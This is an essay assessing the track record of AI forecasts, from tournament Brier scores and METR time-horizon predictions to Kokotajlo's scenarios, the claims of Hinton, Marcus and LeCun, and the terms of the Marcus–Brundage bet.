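The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The formula gives people a reason to be honest, because they get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose you think an event has a 20% chance of happening. If you answer 20%, your expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. It rises to 0.20 if you exaggerate your confidence by answering 0%, and to 0.25 if you hedge by answering 50%.

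In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. Some questions were about how well AI would soon do on particular tests, such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. AI did better than most of the forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given AI's actual result on MATH a 21.4% chance and superforecasters had given it 9.3%. The experts' squared error is therefore (0.214 − 1)², or 0.62, and the superforecasters' is (0.093 − 1)², or 0.82.

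The same calculation works for the tournament's three other results of this kind:

| What AI achieved | Experts' forecast | Experts' score | Superforecasters' forecast | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its result on MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| Its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| Its result on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
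| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Someone who had answered 50% to all four would have beaten both groups.

These results are weak evidence about anyone's skill because the four questions are related, though they look bad, especially for the superforecasters. Someone who wrongly believed in 2022 that language models would improve slowly would have got all four wrong because of that one belief.

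On the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers, however, the superforecasters and the experts (each answering in their own field) were almost equally accurate. Climate experts overestimated progress, whereas AI experts had underestimated it. The climate experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

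Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. This gives some support to people who forecast AI by extrapolation, although the program did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

### The panel's forecast for the end of 2026

A more recent forecast proved wrong much sooner. In the survey that produced the 2050 median for AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

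When the survey opened on 20 April, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days, the record rose by more than four fifths of the amount the experts expected it to rise by New Year.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours, but for 50% success rather than 80%. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of 4.9 hours if its reliability fell as steeply with task length as GPT-5's, or 8.7 hours if failure were equally likely in every hour of work. Both are well above the panel's median of 3.4 hours. The comparison is inexact because METR has changed its tasks since the spring, but the median was almost certainly too low.

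The experts' error may have come from relying on a trend that was already out of date, though they may have reasoned differently. The record was 1.5 hours in April. If it doubled every seven months, METR's older estimate, it would reach 3.4 hours on 31 December, exactly the experts' median forecast. If it doubled every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours.

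The same experts gave a 50% chance that a model would reach 8 hours at 80% success by 2030. The superforecasters' median year was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Models have already reached this level if the more favourable of the two assumptions above is correct.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and thought it more likely than not to fall between 15 and 40. By March, she had decided that her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative", because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original median, so she may have abandoned that forecast too early. It is hard to be sure, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use,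 and the November figure comes from harder tasks.

Cotra also forecast in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. During the summer, as AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided this prediction had failed too. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked and found the result more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known record on the fast side. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He wrote of 2025, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and predicted that companies would instead let models run for longer before answering. His entry for 2026 begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned."

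Both were good predictions. Companies did start training models to reason at length before they answer, and AI agents are now in wide use.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 (54%) right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share judged right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and some of the predictions, such as "The hype is building", were vague enough to be easy. The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions for the following twelve months, counts 33 of 69 (48%) as hits. Kokotajlo's rate is slightly higher, and he was predicting up to three years ahead.

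Kokotajlo's mistakes were mostly about things other than AI's abilities. For 2024 he predicted, "The chip shortage starts to finally let up", but the shortage got worse. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into hostile "territories" by 2026, each with its own software. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed this", though he thought the effect might be larger than outsiders can see. By his account, he also underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots by 2026 when the real number is in the billions.

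Some scepticism is reasonable, since many people speculated about AI in 2021 and this essay is famous partly because it turned out well. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. But luck is a poor explanation for why he got the order of events right. He predicted the move from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves, and then to agents, by asking what someone could build next with the technology of the time. He also challenged anyone who criticised him in hindsight to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate, which is a fair request of people who made no forecast.

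#### How far behind AI 2027 is reality?

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, makes more quantitative predictions. It described the agents of 2025 as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they judged this and most of their other descriptions of that year broadly accurate. On the quantitative predictions, they estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they predicted.

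That average covers very different results. They predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%. They predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Respondents to a 2025 survey also overestimated scores on the software test, expecting 88% by the end of that year when the best was 81%, so forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark results. The respondents underestimated revenue too, expecting the leading companies to earn about half of what they did.

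In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace. They considered their prediction about public interest in AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They had also written that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. In November, they calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This is their least certain result because it relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic.

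They are grading their own work, though they have published their failures. A bigger problem is that the grade depends on the data used. Early in 2026 they found that METR's 80% time horizons were roughly on schedule, having grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, or 0.66 times the pace on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. Naam instead used data from inside AI companies on the tasks employees actually assign, and found that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

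Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a similar set of predictions in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a reviewer judged three of them on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to assess. Aschenbrenner had predicted that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, which the reviewer judged wrong because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. One of the two open predictions was AGI by 2027, meaning models that do the work of an AI researcher.

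### Hinton, Marcus and LeCun

Three older predictions come up whenever people argue about who has been right.

Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both dates have passed. AI has become good at reading several kinds of scan, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists, and many can't find enough of them. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

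His defence is partly reasonable, but he had given bad career advice. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses, so a forecast about reading images couldn't by itself support a forecast about the job.

In March 2022, Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", in which he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". GPT-4 appeared a year later and models have improved a great deal since, so anyone who took the title to mean that progress was about to stop was misled.

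Other claims in the article have held up better. Marcus complained that neural networks were unreliable and made things up, which they still do, though less often. He also wanted researchers to combine them with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. Companies have since gained a lot from connecting models to programming tools and proof checkers, which is at least a step in that direction, although the models are still large neural networks. Because he wrote "may" and gave no date or test score, nobody can calculate a Brier score for his prediction or settle whether it was right.

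Yann LeCun made a more specific prediction in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. His example was that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun thought no text explained this, so a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never gonna learn about this". Within about a year, chatbots could correctly answer what would happen to the object.

LeCun's prediction was clearly wrong, because he chose the example to illustrate what models trained on text could never learn, and they learned it almost at once. He could say that describing what will happen to the object is different from anticipating it well enough to control a robot, and his general argument about physical knowledge may still be right. People who make such claims should probably say which tasks they expect models to fail at, as well as which words they expect them not to produce.

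LeCun has also made a prediction that is open until January 2030. At Davos in January 2025, he said of LLMs that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the central component of an AI system. At the end of 2026, LLMs are still at the centre of the leading companies' products.

### Dates from company leaders

The sceptics have done better against the people who run AI companies. In 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Marcus disputed this forecast in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. He had offered to bet against it, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus was right. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored only 57% on a scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, where 100% means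 matching a well-educated adult.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. By September that may have been true of some teams at AI companies, but it was not true of programming in general. Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant, so his supporters and critics could disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

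Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei had also been too optimistic about AGI arriving by now, as had a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic. But he thinks critics make too much of this. In his view, people who expected AGI too early are far outnumbered by those who dismissed it as science fiction for years and now concede that it might arrive in the 2030s. This is a fair comparison of how many people were wrong, though he gives no count. It does not excuse the executives, whose predicted dates influenced investors and governments far more than an academic's doubts did.

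A missed date can also be a small or a large error. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast from a user called chatgpt21, who expected a score of "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year". The best score then was about 37%, so the prediction was false. Eleven months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools. The prediction could be described as wrong by half or early by a year, but its Brier score is the same either way.

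### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Most of these arguments would be easier to settle if the two sides had agreed beforehand on what would count as being right. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did this when they made a bet on 30 December 2024. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

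At those odds, the bet is attractive to Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. The money matters less than in an ordinary bet, because both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the winner only chooses where the money goes. Marcus asked readers not to infer from the odds that he lacked confidence.

A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide. A task can count even if AI hasn't done it yet, as long as the judges think someone could get AI to do it with modest resources, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

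The judges rule only after the deadline, so AI has not officially completed any of the tasks yet. The right-hand column is a rough reading of the evidence as of December 2026.

| Task | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without spoilers | Plausible, but there is no well-known test at this standard |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
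| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in *The New York Times*, with nothing made up | Unclear, because models still state falsehoods |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Partly met: GPT-6 Astra mastered small turn-based games without instructions |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear, for the same reason as the obituaries |
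| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Partly met: models finish very long programming tasks, but not reliably |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No widely recognised example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No widely recognised example |
| Make Nobel-calibre, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human help | Disputable: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is important enough, but Alpöge guided Claude's approach |
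| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably met, though the agreed test is 20 successes on 20 papers |

Brundage needs AI to succeed at eight of the ten tasks, so if it can't write the books and screenplays, it has to do all the others, including the discovery. One reader commented below the announcement that the books, screenplays and discoveries are close to superintelligence and that Marcus had got a good deal. In January 2025, near the start of the bet, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. They thought AI was very likely to manage several of the tasks by 2030, including the novel (99%) and the proofs (90%).

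Marcus could therefore win the bet even though AI has since done something that most people would have considered harder than almost anything on the list. The ten individual results will be a better guide to how capable AI is in 2027 than who wins. Still, the two men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, which makes it much harder for Marcus to say afterwards that the test never mattered.

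### From benchmarks to jobs and extinction

Someone who predicted AI's test scores well deserves more attention when they predict test scores again, but it is less clear how much they deserve on other subjects.

METR gives three reasons why even an 8-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are more like new recruits than experienced staff, who know their projects and work much faster on them. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to vary enormously between fields. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work, which involves other people and can't be scored automatically. When METR had people judge the work as a whole instead of using a scoring program, AI did substantially worse. A forecaster could therefore predict every METR result correctly and still be wrong about employment,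 much as Hinton was about radiologists.

Social change is even harder to predict. In the same essay, Kokotajlo was right about models but wrong about propaganda, and the person who graded it thought his technical claims were generally more accurate than his social ones. Forecasts of an AI takeover depend on both what AI can do and how companies and governments respond. His record is a good reason to take his forecasts of AI research seriously, but a weaker reason to trust the political forecasts in AI 2027.

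Past accuracy provides almost no evidence about whose extinction forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between how well people did on questions with known answers and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, both groups will have poor Brier scores (0 is perfect and 1 is worst), with 0.83 for the experts and 0.98 for the superforecasters. If he hasn't, both will score almost zero, and the result will barely distinguish between them.

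The same difficulty is much worse for existential risk. After their eight weeks of argument in 2023, the concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The chance of no catastrophe was therefore 80% according to the concerned group and 99.88% according to the sceptics. If you think today that the two groups are equally likely to have the right number, 74 years without a catastrophe should raise your probability that the sceptics had it from 50% to only 56%.
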